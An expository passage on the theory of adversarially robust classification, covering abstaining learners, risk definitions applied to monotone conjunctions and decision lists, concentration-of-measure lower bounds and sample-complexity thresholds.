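The full-support distribution in the theorem also answers part of the objection. Every string can occur under it and the target labels all of them, so nobody can dismiss the awkward strings as impossible. A distribution-free guarantee has to cover every distribution, including this one, which Gourdeau calls "quite unnatural". A critic who finds the distribution contrived therefore has a reason to ask for a weaker guarantee, but hasn't shown that the stronger one is achievable.

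### Letting the learner abstain

One weaker guarantee lets the learner decline to answer. In the dictator example, it can output x_1 when x_1 = x_2 and abstain otherwise. It then never gives a wrong answer, whichever dictator is the target, and never abstains on an unaltered input. But an adversary can make it abstain on any input by flipping one bit. That can be acceptable when there is another way to handle the input, as when a bank passes a doubtful cheque to a clerk, but a spam filter that abstained on every message would be useless.

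Goldwasser and colleagues turn this idea into a learning model for arbitrary test inputs, however far they are from the training data. The learner receives labelled examples from a training distribution P and unlabelled examples from a test distribution Q, which may be completely different. It outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it is willing to answer. In their PQ learning model, the following must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

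Pr over x from P [ x is outside S ] + Pr over x from Q [ x is in S and h(x) ≠ c(x) ] ≤ ε.

If an adversary produced the inputs from Q by altering other inputs, the model compares h's prediction on each altered input with that input's true label, as R^E does.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains h in the ordinary way. It then searches the class for a function that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs, and abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats this until no such function remains, which takes at most 1/ε rounds. In the dictator example, h might be x_1. If many test inputs begin with 10, the algorithm finds that x_2 fits the training data equally well, and then abstains whenever the first two bits differ. If only a few test inputs begin with 10, it may answer them all, but it then makes only a few errors.

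For a class of VC dimension d, with m labelled and m unlabelled examples, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that Rejectron errs on at most a fraction 2ε* of Q and abstains on at most a fraction ε* of P, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2m)/m) + 8 ln(16/δ)/m.

The dictators on 100 bits have VC dimension 6. With a million examples of each kind and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 5.3% for errors and 2.6% for abstentions. A similar theorem covers an adversary who knows h and rewrites any number of test inputs before the learner decides where to abstain. Halving ε takes about four times as many examples, compared with twice as many in ordinary learning, and for some classes this slower rate is provably unavoidable.

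The learner also has to see the test inputs in a batch before it commits to S. Otherwise an adversary could find a single mistake and submit it over and over. Working in batches suits a daily review of uploaded images better than a decision the system must make immediately.

The guarantee also does not limit how often the learner abstains on Q. The abstention rate there is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If the adversary breaks the copy in every input, that distance is 1, so the bound allows the learner to abstain on every input. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) acknowledges that its own related algorithms are not robust to small perturbations, but notes that they may abstain on perturbed inputs instead of misclassifying them.

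### Guarantees for single predictions

PQ learning allows a small fraction of wrong answers. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) instead requires every prediction the learner guarantees to be correct, provided that the target belongs to the known class. The learner reports a radius with each prediction, and the guarantee holds against any adversary who moved the input by less than that radius.

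They work out the best possible learner for four kinds of failure. The first two, true-label loss and stability loss, match R^E and R^C. The third counts only changes to an input that don't change its true label. The fourth assumes that people alter an input only when its true label is unfavourable, as a loan applicant might. In each case the best learner depends on the agreement region, the set of inputs on which all functions in the class that fit the training sample give the same label.

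Under true-label loss, the learner can guarantee that its prediction at z is correct exactly when z is in the agreement region, where every candidate for the truth gives the same label. That label is correct no matter where z came from, so the radius is infinite. Outside the region, at least two candidates disagree and either might be the truth, so no learner can guarantee a correct answer. The same region is optimal when only label-preserving changes count. For the two dictators, once the sample has eliminated all the others, the agreement region consists of the strings with x_1 = x_2.

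Stability loss is more demanding because the learner must give the label of an original input that it cannot see. It can guarantee its answer on z at a given radius only if every input within that radius is in the agreement region and they all have the same label. This is stricter than R^C, which ignores originals that never occur in the data. In the three-copies example, the majority vote has R^C = 0, but no learner can guarantee its answer on 000 against a single flip. The guarantee would have to cover an original of 100, on which the dictators disagree, even though 100 never occurs in the data.

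Balcan and colleagues define a safely-reliable region to measure how often an adversary can force an abstention. It is the set of inputs that stay within the learner's guarantee after any allowed change. For the two dictators, this region contains none of the data at budget 1. For linear separators, it can be large when the inputs follow a log-concave distribution (a family that includes the normal distribution) with mean zero and unit variance in every direction. If the adversary can move an input by a distance η_1, the region under true-label loss has probability at least 1 − 2η_1, minus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. With η_1 = 0.05, the learner can answer correctly on nearly 90% of inputs whatever the adversary does. Under stability loss, guaranteeing a radius η_2 after the attack lowers the bound by a further 2η_2.

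### Later work on abstention

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) extends PQ learning to data that no function in the class fits perfectly, for classes that polynomials can closely bracket from above and below. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies PQ learning to a learner that imitates an expert's actions step by step and has to recognise when to stop.

The main obstacle is computation. Rejectron must repeatedly find the function in the class that makes the fewest errors on a labelled set. For dictators it can try all n functions, but for many simple classes finding the best one is NP-hard. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that letting the learner reject only the whole test set, instead of individual inputs, makes learning no easier if the guarantee has to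 hold for every distribution. Any efficient learner of this kind yields an efficient PQ learner, so known hardness results for PQ learning carry over. These include results for halfspaces, which are rules that divide inputs by a line, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

Membership queries remove this obstacle for halfspaces. Klivans and colleagues give an efficient PQ learner that works for any pair of training and test distributions if it can query the labels of points of its choice before receiving the test inputs. For the two dictators, one query on a string beginning with 10 would identify the target, so the learner would no longer need to abstain.

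## Monotone conjunctions: one learned rule scored under each definition

A monotone conjunction outputs 1 if every bit on a chosen list is 1, and 0 otherwise. "Monotone" means the rule never requires a bit to be 0. The car-hire firm's rule, which accepts a driver only if both boxes are ticked, is a monotone conjunction of two variables.

For a conjunction, only the balls around strings that satisfy it, or nearly satisfy it, contain both labels, whereas for a parity every ball does. The target's R^C therefore lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how many variables the conjunction contains.

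### The target against a rule that always says no

Take a target c that requires k bits, and let all strings be equally likely. The adversary can flip one bit. The output of c then differs from the original label in two cases:

- All k required bits are 1. The label is 1, and clearing any required bit changes the output to 0. This has probability 1/2^k.
- Exactly one required bit is 0. The label is 0, and setting that bit changes the output to 1. This has probability k/2^k.

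If two or more required bits are 0, one flip leaves the output at 0. So

R^C_1(c, c) = (k + 1)/2^k.

The constant 0 fails only on strings with label 1, so its R^C is 1/2^k at every budget. With k = 3, the target has an R^C of 1/2 and the constant has 1/8. No hypothesis can have a lower R^C than the constant here, by the same pairing argument as for parities. We can pair each string that meets the requirements with the string that differs from it only at one fixed required bit. Every hypothesis fails on at least one string in each pair. There is one pair for each string that meets the requirements, so every hypothesis fails on at least 1/2^k of all strings.

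The order reverses under R^E. The target has risk 0. The constant is wrong on every string with label 1, and the adversary can reach such a string from any input with at most one required bit missing. The constant's risk is therefore (k + 1)/2^k, which is 1/2 when k = 3.

Adding irrelevant variables to the target gives rules that lie between these two. For k = 3 and budget 1, the scores are:

| Hypothesis | Ordinary error | R^E | R^C |
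|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Target plus 1 irrelevant variable | 6.25% | 31.25% | 31.25% |
| Target plus 10 irrelevant variables | 12.49% | 49.96% | 12.54% |
| Constant 0 | 12.5% | 50% | 12.5% |

Each extra requirement makes the rule refuse more inputs that it should accept, so the ordinary error and R^E go up. R^C goes down because a longer list of requirements is harder to satisfy, so the adversary can turn fewer refusals into acceptances.

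For long targets, both risks are tiny at budget 1. With k = 20, the target's R^C is 0.002%. The two risks can still differ for these targets at larger budgets, so a single score that covers every budget is helpful.

### Average distance to a failure

Diochnos and colleagues use such a score. Their robustness measure is the average number of bits an adversary must flip to turn a uniformly random input into a failure, so a higher number is better. They calculate it for any conjunction h and any target c by sorting the variables into three groups. Mutual variables appear in both h and c, undiscovered variables only in c, and wrong variables only in h. If there are m, u and w of these, then h has length |h| = m + w, c has length |c| = m + u, and the ordinary error is

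(2^u + 2^w − 2)/2^(m+u+w).

The average distance to a failure depends on the definition:

- Under prediction-change, it is exactly |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|).
- Under corrupted-instance (the definition behind R^C), it is between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2.
- Under error-region (the definition behind R^E), it is infinite if h = c. Otherwise it is between min(|h|, |c|)/16 and min(|h|, |c|) + 1.

The prediction-change formula is easy to check. In a random input, half of the variables in h are 0 on average, and the adversary must set every one of those to 1 to make h output 1. In the rare input where all the variables in h are 1, setting any one of them to 0 changes the output. The formula does not depend on the length of the target.

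Under the error-region definition, the adversary needs a string on which one conjunction outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. Satisfying the shorter conjunction and leaving the longer one unsatisfied usually takes the fewest flips, so the number needed depends on the length of the shorter one. If h has 100 variables and c has 20, 21 flips can cause an error-region failure from any input, while some inputs need 100 flips under the corrupted-instance definition.

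### FIND-S keeps every variable

FIND-S is a standard learning algorithm for conjunctions. It starts with the conjunction of all n variables. For each example with label 1, it drops every variable that is 0 in that example, because the target c cannot include a variable that is 0 in an example it labels 1. It ignores examples with label 0. FIND-S never drops a variable that is in c, so its hypothesis h is at least as long as c, and h errs only by assigning label 0 to examples that c labels 1.

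Diochnos and colleagues ran FIND-S on 100-bit strings with 7,232 uniformly random examples, enough to guarantee an error of at most 1% with probability 95% under any distribution. They tried 30 target sizes from 1 to 100, with 500 runs per size. Each run used a new random target, a new sample, and 10,000 further inputs to estimate the average distance to a failure.

For targets of up to eight variables, FIND-S always found the target. When the target has eight variables, about 28 of the 7,232 examples have label 1, and each eliminates half of the remaining irrelevant variables on average. For targets of 20 or more variables, FIND-S almost always returned its starting point, the conjunction of all 100 variables. A random string satisfies a 20-variable target about once in a million, so fewer than one run in a hundred contains any example with label 1. The learned rule had an ordinary error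 of about one in a million, because both it and the target assign label 0 to nearly every string.

This rule scored about 50 under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, whatever the target. It scored about |c|/2 under the error-region definition, or about 10 for a target of 20 variables and 25 for a target of 50.

To see why, suppose the car-hire firm's form has 100 boxes, of which 20 matter, and the learned rule requires all 100. On a random form, about ten of the 20 boxes that matter are empty. Filling in those ten makes the driver eligible, but the learned rule's output is still "no" because some of the other 80 boxes are empty. This is an error-region failure, even though the rule's output never changed. Changing the output to "yes" would require filling in about 50 boxes, since about half of the 100 are empty.

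At a budget of ten flips, the same rule has an R^E of 59% and an R^C of about one in a million. A rule that exactly matches an eight-variable target has a robustness of about 4 under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, less than a tenth that of a rule that has learned nothing from its sample.

Diochnos and colleagues take the gap as a reason to use the error-region definition by default. This is persuasive if changed forms describe drivers whose circumstances have changed, since the learned rule would turn away people who now qualify. If the changes are clerical errors, refusing is still correct, and 50 is the fair score. The experiment is also lopsided, since always refusing is correct on all but one in a million random forms. The adversary has to alter a tenth of the form before the scores under the two definitions clearly differ. More data would help FIND-S, but getting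 even a few examples with label 1 would take millions of examples, and Gourdeau proves that the sample needed for a low R^E on this class grows exponentially with the budget.

### The swapping algorithm and a much smaller gap

The second learner, the swapping algorithm, comes from Leslie Valiant's model of evolution as a form of learning. It keeps one conjunction at a time and considers adding a variable, removing one, or swapping one for another. It estimates the accuracy of each candidate on random examples and moves to one that is clearly better than the current conjunction. If there is none, it chooses among those that are about as good, including the current one.

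The algorithm also limits the length of its conjunctions. For an error tolerance of 1%, the limit is eight variables, because a conjunction that long accepts only one random string in 256. It therefore cannot be wrong very often about a long target. The algorithm finds targets of up to eight variables exactly and returns an eight-variable conjunction for longer ones.

For targets of 20 or more variables, the three scores are nearly equal, at about 4. The learned rule is now shorter than the target, and the way to cause an error with the fewest flips is to satisfy the rule's eight variables. This takes four flips on average and leaves the target unsatisfied. The rule then labels the changed string positive, while the original label and the correct label of the changed string are both negative, so the change counts as a failure under all three definitions. For targets of 9 to 19 variables,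 the scores still differ slightly.

So the size of the gap depends on the kind of mistake a learner makes. FIND-S errs by requiring too many variables, which an adversary can expose without changing the output of h, whereas the swapping algorithm requires too few, which an adversary exposes by making h output true. For long targets, FIND-S ranks above the swapping algorithm under all three definitions. With a 20-variable target, FIND-S scores 50 and the swapping algorithm 4 under two of the definitions, but under the error-region definition the scores are 10 and 4.

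### A limit for every imperfect classifier

Diochnos and colleagues prove a limit on how low R^E can be for every classifier and every target, not just conjunctions, when the inputs are uniformly random bit strings.

R^E measures how many inputs lie within ρ flips of the error region, so the question is which error region of a given size has the fewest strings nearby. This is an isoperimetric problem, like finding the shape in the plane that encloses a given area with the shortest boundary, which is a disc. Harper proved in 1966 that the answer on the hypercube is a Hamming ball, the set of all strings within some distance of a centre.

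Suppose n = 10,000 and the classifier errs on 1% of strings. If the errors form a ball around the all-zeros string, they are the strings with the fewest ones. The number of ones in a random string has mean 5,000 and standard deviation 50, so the lowest 1% have at most about 4,884 ones. An adversary with 117 flips can reach this region from any string with up to 5,001 ones, which is slightly more than half of all strings. Any other error region of the same size is at least as easy to reach, so R^E is at least 50% for every classifier with 1% error. With 234 flips, this lower bound rises to 99%.

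For large n, the number of flips that takes the risk from μ to μ′ is at most about

(√n/2) · (Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. Going from 1% to 50% takes about 1.17√n flips. A slightly weaker bound of 1.52√n holds for every n.

As a share of the input, this number shrinks as n grows, from 12% of the bits at n = 100 to 1.2% at n = 10,000 and 0.12% at n = 1,000,000. Making the classifier more accurate helps only slowly. Cutting the error by a factor of 10,000, from 1% to one in a million, roughly doubles the number of flips, to 2.38√n.

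Real error regions can be much easier to reach than a Hamming ball. For FIND-S with a 20-variable target and n = 100, the bound implies that about 24 flips are enough to bring R^E to 1/2, but the adversary needs only about 10.

### Concentrated distributions

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2019) extends this result from the uniform distribution to any distribution with concentration of measure, which means that almost every input is close to any set that holds at least half of the probability. The concentration function α(b) is the largest share of inputs that can lie further than b from such a set. For uniform strings with n = 10,000, α(117) is just under 1%.

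By their theorem, if the ordinary error of h is greater than α(b), then R^E at budget b is greater than 1/2, and R^E at budget b + b₂ is at least 1 − α(b₂).

The same numbers illustrate the proof of the first part. Suppose that h errs on 1% of inputs, but that at most half of all inputs are within 117 flips of an error. Let S be the set of remaining inputs. S has at least half of the probability, so fewer than 1% of inputs lie more than 117 flips from S. Since errors make up 1% of inputs, at least one error must lie within 117 flips of some member of S. This is a contradiction, because every member of S is more than 117 flips from every error.

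Many standard distributions are concentrated, including uniform points on a high-dimensional sphere, normal distributions, random permutations, and strings of independent bits, however biased each bit is. For such strings, an inequality that Mahloujifar and colleagues take from Talagrand implies that about 2.3√n flips raise the R^E of a classifier with 1% error to 1/2. That is 230 flips at n = 10,000, about twice the figure for uniform strings. The general method gives worse constants than the exact isoperimetric result but the same dependence on √n.

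### The perfect classifier escapes

The theorem requires the ordinary error to exceed α(b), so it does not apply if h = c. In that case R^E is 0 at every budget, as with parities, so FIND-S has infinite error-region robustness when it finds a short target.

R^C has no such exception. Suppose that the target labels half of the uniform strings 1 and half 0. With n = 10,000, all but about 1% of strings lie within 117 flips of a string labeled 1, and the same holds for label 0. An adversary with a budget of 117 flips can therefore move at least 98% of inputs to a string with the opposite label, so the target itself has an R^C of at least 98%. This geometry raises R^E only if the classifier makes mistakes, but it raises R^C whenever both labels are common.

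### Natural images

None of these theorems covers photographs, because their pixels are neither uniform nor independent. Both papers that prove the theorems acknowledge this. Whether the theorems matter for image classifiers depends on how concentrated real images are.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated this from samples in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They searched for a region that contains a given share of the images but has as few other images nearby as possible. If a classifier made its mistakes exactly there, its R^E would be the share of images in or near the region. For CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range in each pixel, they found a region that holds 14% of the images, or 29% when nearby images are included. A robustly trained network with a similar ordinary error, 13%, failed on 53% of images under attack. On MNIST, with much larger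 changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range, the gap was smaller: 8% of images were in or near the region, and a robustly trained network failed on 11% under attack.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched for regions on one side of a flat boundary. For CIFAR-10 at the same budget, the earlier method had shown that a classifier with about 5% error could in principle withstand attack on 82% of images. Their search raised this to above 93%. On this evidence, concentration is not the main reason networks fail on CIFAR-10.

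These estimates show that a suitable error region exists, not that any learner could find a classifier whose mistakes fall there. The search can choose any region of the right size, regardless of how the images in it are labeled, so *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that a realistic limit must take the labels into account. Comparing a limit on R^E with attack results that use the original label is also reasonable only if such small changes rarely alter what an image shows.

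*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of the space of possible images each class occupies. The share shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew, so the classes are far more tightly packed than the theorems assume. With these estimates, a well-known theorem of this kind, which covers even perfect classifiers, gave a lower bound on the adversary's success that was negative, and therefore uninformative. The estimates are rough, because the researchers had to generate most of the images by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred or a few thousand originals per class.

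Larger images were nevertheless easier to attack. The same team trained 192 networks on three image collections, each at four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. For the most robust network at each resolution, they measured the average squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Between the lowest and highest resolutions, this fell by a factor of about six for photographs of food and more than twenty for AI-generated pictures sorted by the program that made them. The number of pixels rose by a factor of 39, so the total squared change went up even though the change per pixel fell. The number of flips on the hypercube also grows in total but shrinks as a share of the input. This resemblance does not establish a common cause, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or the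 design of the networks.

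## Conjunctions and decision lists: how much data exact-in-the-ball robustness needs

On a target of 20 variables, FIND-S had an R^E of 59% at a budget of ten flips, although its ordinary error was about one in a million. In 2022 Gourdeau and colleagues proved that the number of examples any learning algorithm needs for a low R^E on monotone conjunctions grows exponentially with the budget ρ, even when all strings are equally likely. For any constant κ below 2, the learner needs more than 2^(κρ) examples once ρ is large enough.

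### Two targets that a sample cannot tell apart

The proof uses two monotone conjunctions, c_1 and c_2, that require 2ρ bits each and have no bit in common. With ρ = 10, c_1 might require bits 1 to 20 and c_2 bits 21 to 40. A random string satisfies c_1 with probability 1/2^20, about one in a million, and the same goes for c_2. The two conjunctions depend on different bits, so the chance that both give label 0 to all m examples in a sample is

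(1 − 2^(−2ρ))^(2m).

This is at least 1/2 when m is at most about 0.35 × 4^ρ, or about 363,000 examples for ρ = 10. With a sample of that size, there is still at least an even chance that every label is 0 under both conjunctions, in which case the learner cannot tell which is the target.

An adversary, however, can easily reach a string on which c_1 and c_2 disagree. A typical input has about ten 0s among the 20 bits of c_1, and setting those bits to 1 satisfies c_1 but almost always leaves c_2 unsatisfied. Gourdeau and colleagues show that R^E_ρ(c_1, c_2) is at least (1 − 2^(−2ρ))/2, just under 1/2, by counting only the inputs from which the adversary can satisfy one particular conjunction. The exact figure is higher because the adversary can satisfy whichever conjunction is closer. At ρ = 10, an input is safe only if it has more than ten 0s among the bits of c_1 and more than ten among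 the bits of c_2. This is true of 17% of inputs, so R^E_10(c_1, c_2) is 83%.

The argument then ends as it did for the two dictators. A fair coin chooses the target. By the triangle inequality, the risks of any hypothesis against c_1 and c_2 add up to at least 83%, so they average at least 41.5%. A learner that simply guessed one of the two conjunctions would match this figure, with a risk of 0 if it was right and 83% if it was wrong. Since the sample is uninformative at least half the time, the learner's expected R^E is at least 21% for one of the two targets. (The rougher bound of just under 1/2 gives just under 12.5%, which is enough for the theorem.)

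The constant κ appears because of the factor 0.35. The argument rules out samples of up to 0.35 × 2^(2ρ) examples, which exceeds 2^(κρ) for any κ below 2 once ρ is large enough. A budget of ρ = 2 flips is enough for κ = 1, and ρ = 6 is enough for κ = 1.7.

### What ordinary learning costs

The number of examples needed to PAC learn conjunctions grows only linearly with n. The 7,232 examples in the FIND-S experiment were enough for n = 100, whatever the budget. A sample with only 0 labels is harmless here, because a learner that always answers 0 is wrong on one string in a million.

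The same constant has an R^C of one in a million against either target, at every budget. The exponential data requirement therefore applies only to R^E, since a learner needs no data to achieve a low R^C for these two targets.

If the changes are real, as when a car-hire applicant meets the missing requirements, needing this much data is not a flaw in R^E. When no past applicant has qualified, the firm cannot tell from its records which 20 boxes matter, and R^E correctly reflects the learner's ignorance of the rule. The learner lacks labels for points near the data. A bound in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* implies that 7,232 examples would again be enough if the learner could find a conjunction that matched the true rule throughout the ball around each example.

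### Why the threshold is logarithmic

Each extra flip in the budget quadruples the lower bound on sample size. How the bound compares with n depends on how the budget grows as inputs get longer. The table gives the largest sample with an even chance of containing only 0 labels.

| Budget | n = 1,024 | n = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 flips | 355 | 355 |
| log₂ n flips | 363,000 | 381 billion |
| √n flips | 6 × 10^18 | about 10^616 |

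With a budget of log₂ n, the lower bound on the sample size is 0.35n², which is polynomial but far more than ordinary learning needs. With a budget of C log₂ n, the bound is 0.35n^(2C), also polynomial for any fixed C. If the budget grows faster than every multiple of log n, the bound grows faster than every polynomial, so no learner is efficient. The bound does not rule out efficient learning at budgets of order log n or below.

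The bound also holds for every class that contains the monotone conjunctions. A learner for a larger class must still succeed on the targets c_1 and c_2, and the proof holds for any hypothesis the learner outputs. Linear classifiers are one such class, because a conjunction of k bits is the rule "output 1 if the sum of these bits is at least k".

Classes that contain only some of these functions can be much easier to learn. Majority functions, for example, are linear classifiers that output the more common value among an odd number of relevant bits. Gourdeau shows that about n log n uniformly random examples identify a majority function exactly, which gives R^E = 0 at every budget. The learner counts how often each bit agrees with the label. For n = 100, a relevant bit agrees at least 54% of the time and an irrelevant one 50%. The lower bound doesn't apply to majority functions because they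 output 1 on half of all strings, so a sample of reasonable size almost certainly contains both labels.

### Log-Lipschitz distributions

The lower bound holds under the uniform distribution. The matching positive results cover a wider family, the α-log-Lipschitz distributions under which parities are exactly learnable. One flip changes a string's probability by a factor of at most α, so for any two strings x and x′ that differ in one bit,

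|log D(x) − log D(x′)| ≤ log α.

Equivalently, given all but one bit of an input, each value of the remaining bit has probability at least η = 1/(1 + α). Any particular setting of s bits therefore has probability at least η^s and at most (1 − η)^s.

The uniform distribution has α = 1. Independent biased bits also qualify, as long as no bit is too close to certain, and so do bits that depend on each other to a limited degree. Gourdeau's example of correlated features is a person's height and weight. Suppose that one bit records "tall" and another "heavy", that each is 1 for half of people, and that the two agree for 80% of people. The string 11 then has probability 0.4 and 10 has probability 0.1, so α is 4. With 99% agreement α rises to 99, and if one bit is a copy of the other, as in the dictator example, no finite α works.

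Gourdeau considers this a natural assumption because it allows features to depend on each other but not to be redundant. It is reasonable for a form with loosely related boxes, but much less so for images. In a black-and-white scan, a pixel surrounded by white ones is nearly always white, so α would have to be very large, and the guarantees get worse quickly as α grows.

### Short targets and long targets

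In 2019 Gourdeau and colleagues proved that FIND-S, given enough examples, learns monotone conjunctions under R^E when the distribution is log-Lipschitz and the budget is of order log n. The proof treats short and long targets separately.

A short target turns up in the data. FIND-S drops an irrelevant variable when it sees an example with label 1 in which that variable is 0. If the target has l variables, such an example has probability at least η^(l+1). A sample of

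(ln n + ln(1/δ)) / η^(l+1)

examples is therefore enough to remove every irrelevant variable with probability at least 1 − δ. FIND-S then has the exact target, and R^E is 0.

When the target is long, the adversary can rarely cause an error. FIND-S can be wrong only on strings that satisfy the target, so the adversary must set all l required bits to 1. Gourdeau and colleagues bound how many of these bits are 0 in a random input by revealing them one at a time. Whatever the earlier bits were, the next is 0 with probability at least η, so at least ηl of these bits are 0 on average. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality shows that the number rarely falls far below this. If l is at least both 2ρ/η and (8/η²) ln(1/ε), at most a fraction ε of inputs have ρ or fewer zeros among the required bits. R^E is then at most ε, even if FIND-S has learned nothing from its sample.

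Learning is efficient if every target too short to be safe is short enough to find. For a budget of log₂ n and large n, the safety boundary is 2(1 + α) log₂ n variables. Finding a target of that length takes about n^p examples, up to a logarithmic factor, where p = 2(1 + α) log₂(1 + α). For the uniform distribution, the number is n^4, compared with nearly n² in the lower bound. For α = 4, the value in the height and weight example, it is about n^23.

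Exact counts show more clearly how much data the learner needs. Suppose the strings are uniform with n = 100, the adversary's budget is ten, and the learner wants an R^E of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

- Targets with 35 or more variables are safe whatever FIND-S has learned, because fewer than 1% of inputs are within ten flips of satisfying them.
- Targets with 34 or fewer variables have to be found, and 261 billion examples are enough for FIND-S to do so.
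- No learner can manage with 5.9 billion. Two disjoint conjunctions of 34 variables have an R^E of 2.4% to each other, and a sample of that size has at least an even chance of containing only 0 labels under both.

Ordinary learning with the same tolerance and confidence takes 7,232 examples. So "efficient" here refers to how the number of examples needed grows with n, and an efficient learner may still need more data than anyone could collect.

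### Decision lists

A decision list is a series of tests, each with an answer attached, and its output is the answer for the first test that the input passes. The car-hire firm might refuse anyone whose licence is suspended, otherwise accept anyone with insurance, otherwise accept anyone with a guarantor, and otherwise refuse. In a k-decision list, each test is a conjunction of at most k conditions, each requiring a bit to be 1 or to be 0. Ronald Rivest introduced these lists in 1987 and showed that they are PAC-learnable. They include the monotone conjunctions, since a list can check the required boxes one at a time, refuse if any is empty, and otherwise accept, so the exponential lower bound applies to them too.

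Decision lists have the same problem as parities under R^C, though to a lesser degree. In the car-hire list, ticking or clearing the "suspended" box changes the answer for every applicant with insurance. If all forms are equally likely, half of the applicants have insurance, so the correct list has an R^C of at least 1/2 at budget 1.

For decision lists that test one bit at a time, the proof of the positive result follows the one for conjunctions. Suppose the target c and the hypothesis h disagree on some input that stops within the first d tests of both lists. At most 2d bits determine where that input stops, so the strings that stop at the same two places have probability at least η^(2d), and c and h disagree on all of them. If the ordinary error of h is below η^(2d), no such input exists, so every error involves a string that gets past the first d tests of at least one list. This requires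 d particular bits to all have the right values, which is as hard for the adversary to arrange as satisfying a long conjunction.

An ordinary learner with a small enough error tolerance is therefore also a robust learner. With uniform strings, a budget of ten and a target R^E of 1%, the proof requires d = 37 and an ordinary error below 1/2^74. Ordinary PAC learning would take more than 10^22 examples to reach that error.

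### Tests with several conditions

In ordinary learning, k-decision lists are no harder to learn than lists with one-bit tests. The learner creates a feature for each conjunction of up to k conditions, on the order of n^k features in total, so that every test uses a single feature. This reduction no longer works against an adversary, because flipping one input bit affects every feature that includes it, and log n flips can change n or more features.

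Gourdeau and colleagues (2022) took a different approach, writing the error region as a union of simple pieces, one for each pair of places where an input can stop in c and in h with different answers. To stop at a given test, an input must fail all the earlier ones. Failing a test means violating at least one of its conditions, so each earlier test becomes a clause that joins at most k conditions with "or". Each piece is then a set of clauses that must all hold, called a k-CNF formula.

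Their main theorem states that if such a formula holds with probability below some fixed polynomial in ε and 1/n, which depends on k and α, then only a fraction ε of inputs lie within log n flips of satisfying it. To prove it, they pick out as many clauses as possible that share no variables, then consider two cases.

- There are many of these clauses. A random input violates a good share of them, since each is false with probability at least η^k. One flip can repair only one, because they have no variables in common, so the adversary runs out of flips.
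- There are few of them, at most some multiple of log n for a fixed ε. They involve few enough variables that the number of ways to set them is polynomial in n. Every other clause shares a variable with one of the chosen clauses, or it would have been chosen too. Fixing the variables therefore either satisfies that clause or removes a condition from it. The formula splits into polynomially many formulas with at most k − 1 conditions per clause.

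Repeating the argument on these shorter formulas eventually gives clauses with one condition each. Such a formula is a conjunction, which the earlier proof covers. Adding up the resulting bounds shows that a k-decision list with a small enough ordinary error has an R^E below ε, so for fixed k the class is efficiently learnable at a budget of log n.

The polynomial has a high degree in 1/ε, of order 8^k (1 + α)^(2k²), which equals 16,384 for k = 2 under the uniform distribution. Gourdeau's thesis gives a separate argument with much lower degrees for 2-decision lists and for lists whose tests never require a 0. The high degree probably reflects the method of proof more than the difficulty of the task, because the learner is an ordinary one run at extreme accuracy and makes no use of the budget. The lower bound can't confirm this, since it does not depend on k, α or ε.

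### Decision trees and the general question

A decision tree also tests one bit at a time, but the result determines which test comes next. Gourdeau proves that if two trees disagree rarely enough, their R^E to each other at a budget of log n is small as well. The required bound on disagreement is again polynomial, this time also in the size of the trees. Using this result for efficient robust learning requires an ordinary PAC learner for decision trees, and nobody knows one that runs in polynomial time. Searching through all trees of a given size would need only polynomially many examples, but far too much computing time. Efficient learners exist for special cases, such as monotone trees under the uniform distribution.

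When Gourdeau completed the thesis in 2023, the known thresholds were as follows.

| Class | Distributions | Largest budget with polynomial sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Any non-trivial class | all | 0 |
| Monotone conjunctions, k-decision lists | log-Lipschitz | order log n |
| Parities | log-Lipschitz | n |
| Majorities | uniform | n |
| Linear classifiers | log-Lipschitz | at most order log n, exact value open |

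Gourdeau and colleagues ask whether every sample-efficient PAC learner is also robust to log n flips under the uniform distribution. All the classes in the table are consistent with the answer being yes.

For arbitrary classes, however, the answer is no. With n = 1,000, a ball of radius ten contains about 2.7 × 10^23 strings. If a random subset of the hypercube contains one string in 10^23, about 93% of inputs will be within ten flips of it. A class made up of the constant 0 and the function that outputs 1 exactly on this subset is trivial to PAC learn, since answering 0 is almost never wrong. But no sample of realistic size can distinguish the two functions, and the R^E of either one measured against the other is about 93%. The same construction works for every large n, because the number of strings in a ball of radius log n grows faster than any polynomial in n.

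The question is therefore which classes have error regions that cannot scatter like this. Decision lists have such regions because a few clauses describe each piece. Gourdeau suggests that studying how "nice" subsets of the hypercube expand might give a positive answer for other classes.

### Other distributions and recent work

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved a different lower bound in 2020. According to Gourdeau and colleagues, it applies when the inputs come from any of a broad family of concentrated distributions, including normal distributions and strings of independent bits, and the class has two members that disagree on an exponentially small share of inputs. A robust learner then needs 2^(Ω(ρ²/n)) examples, where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent.

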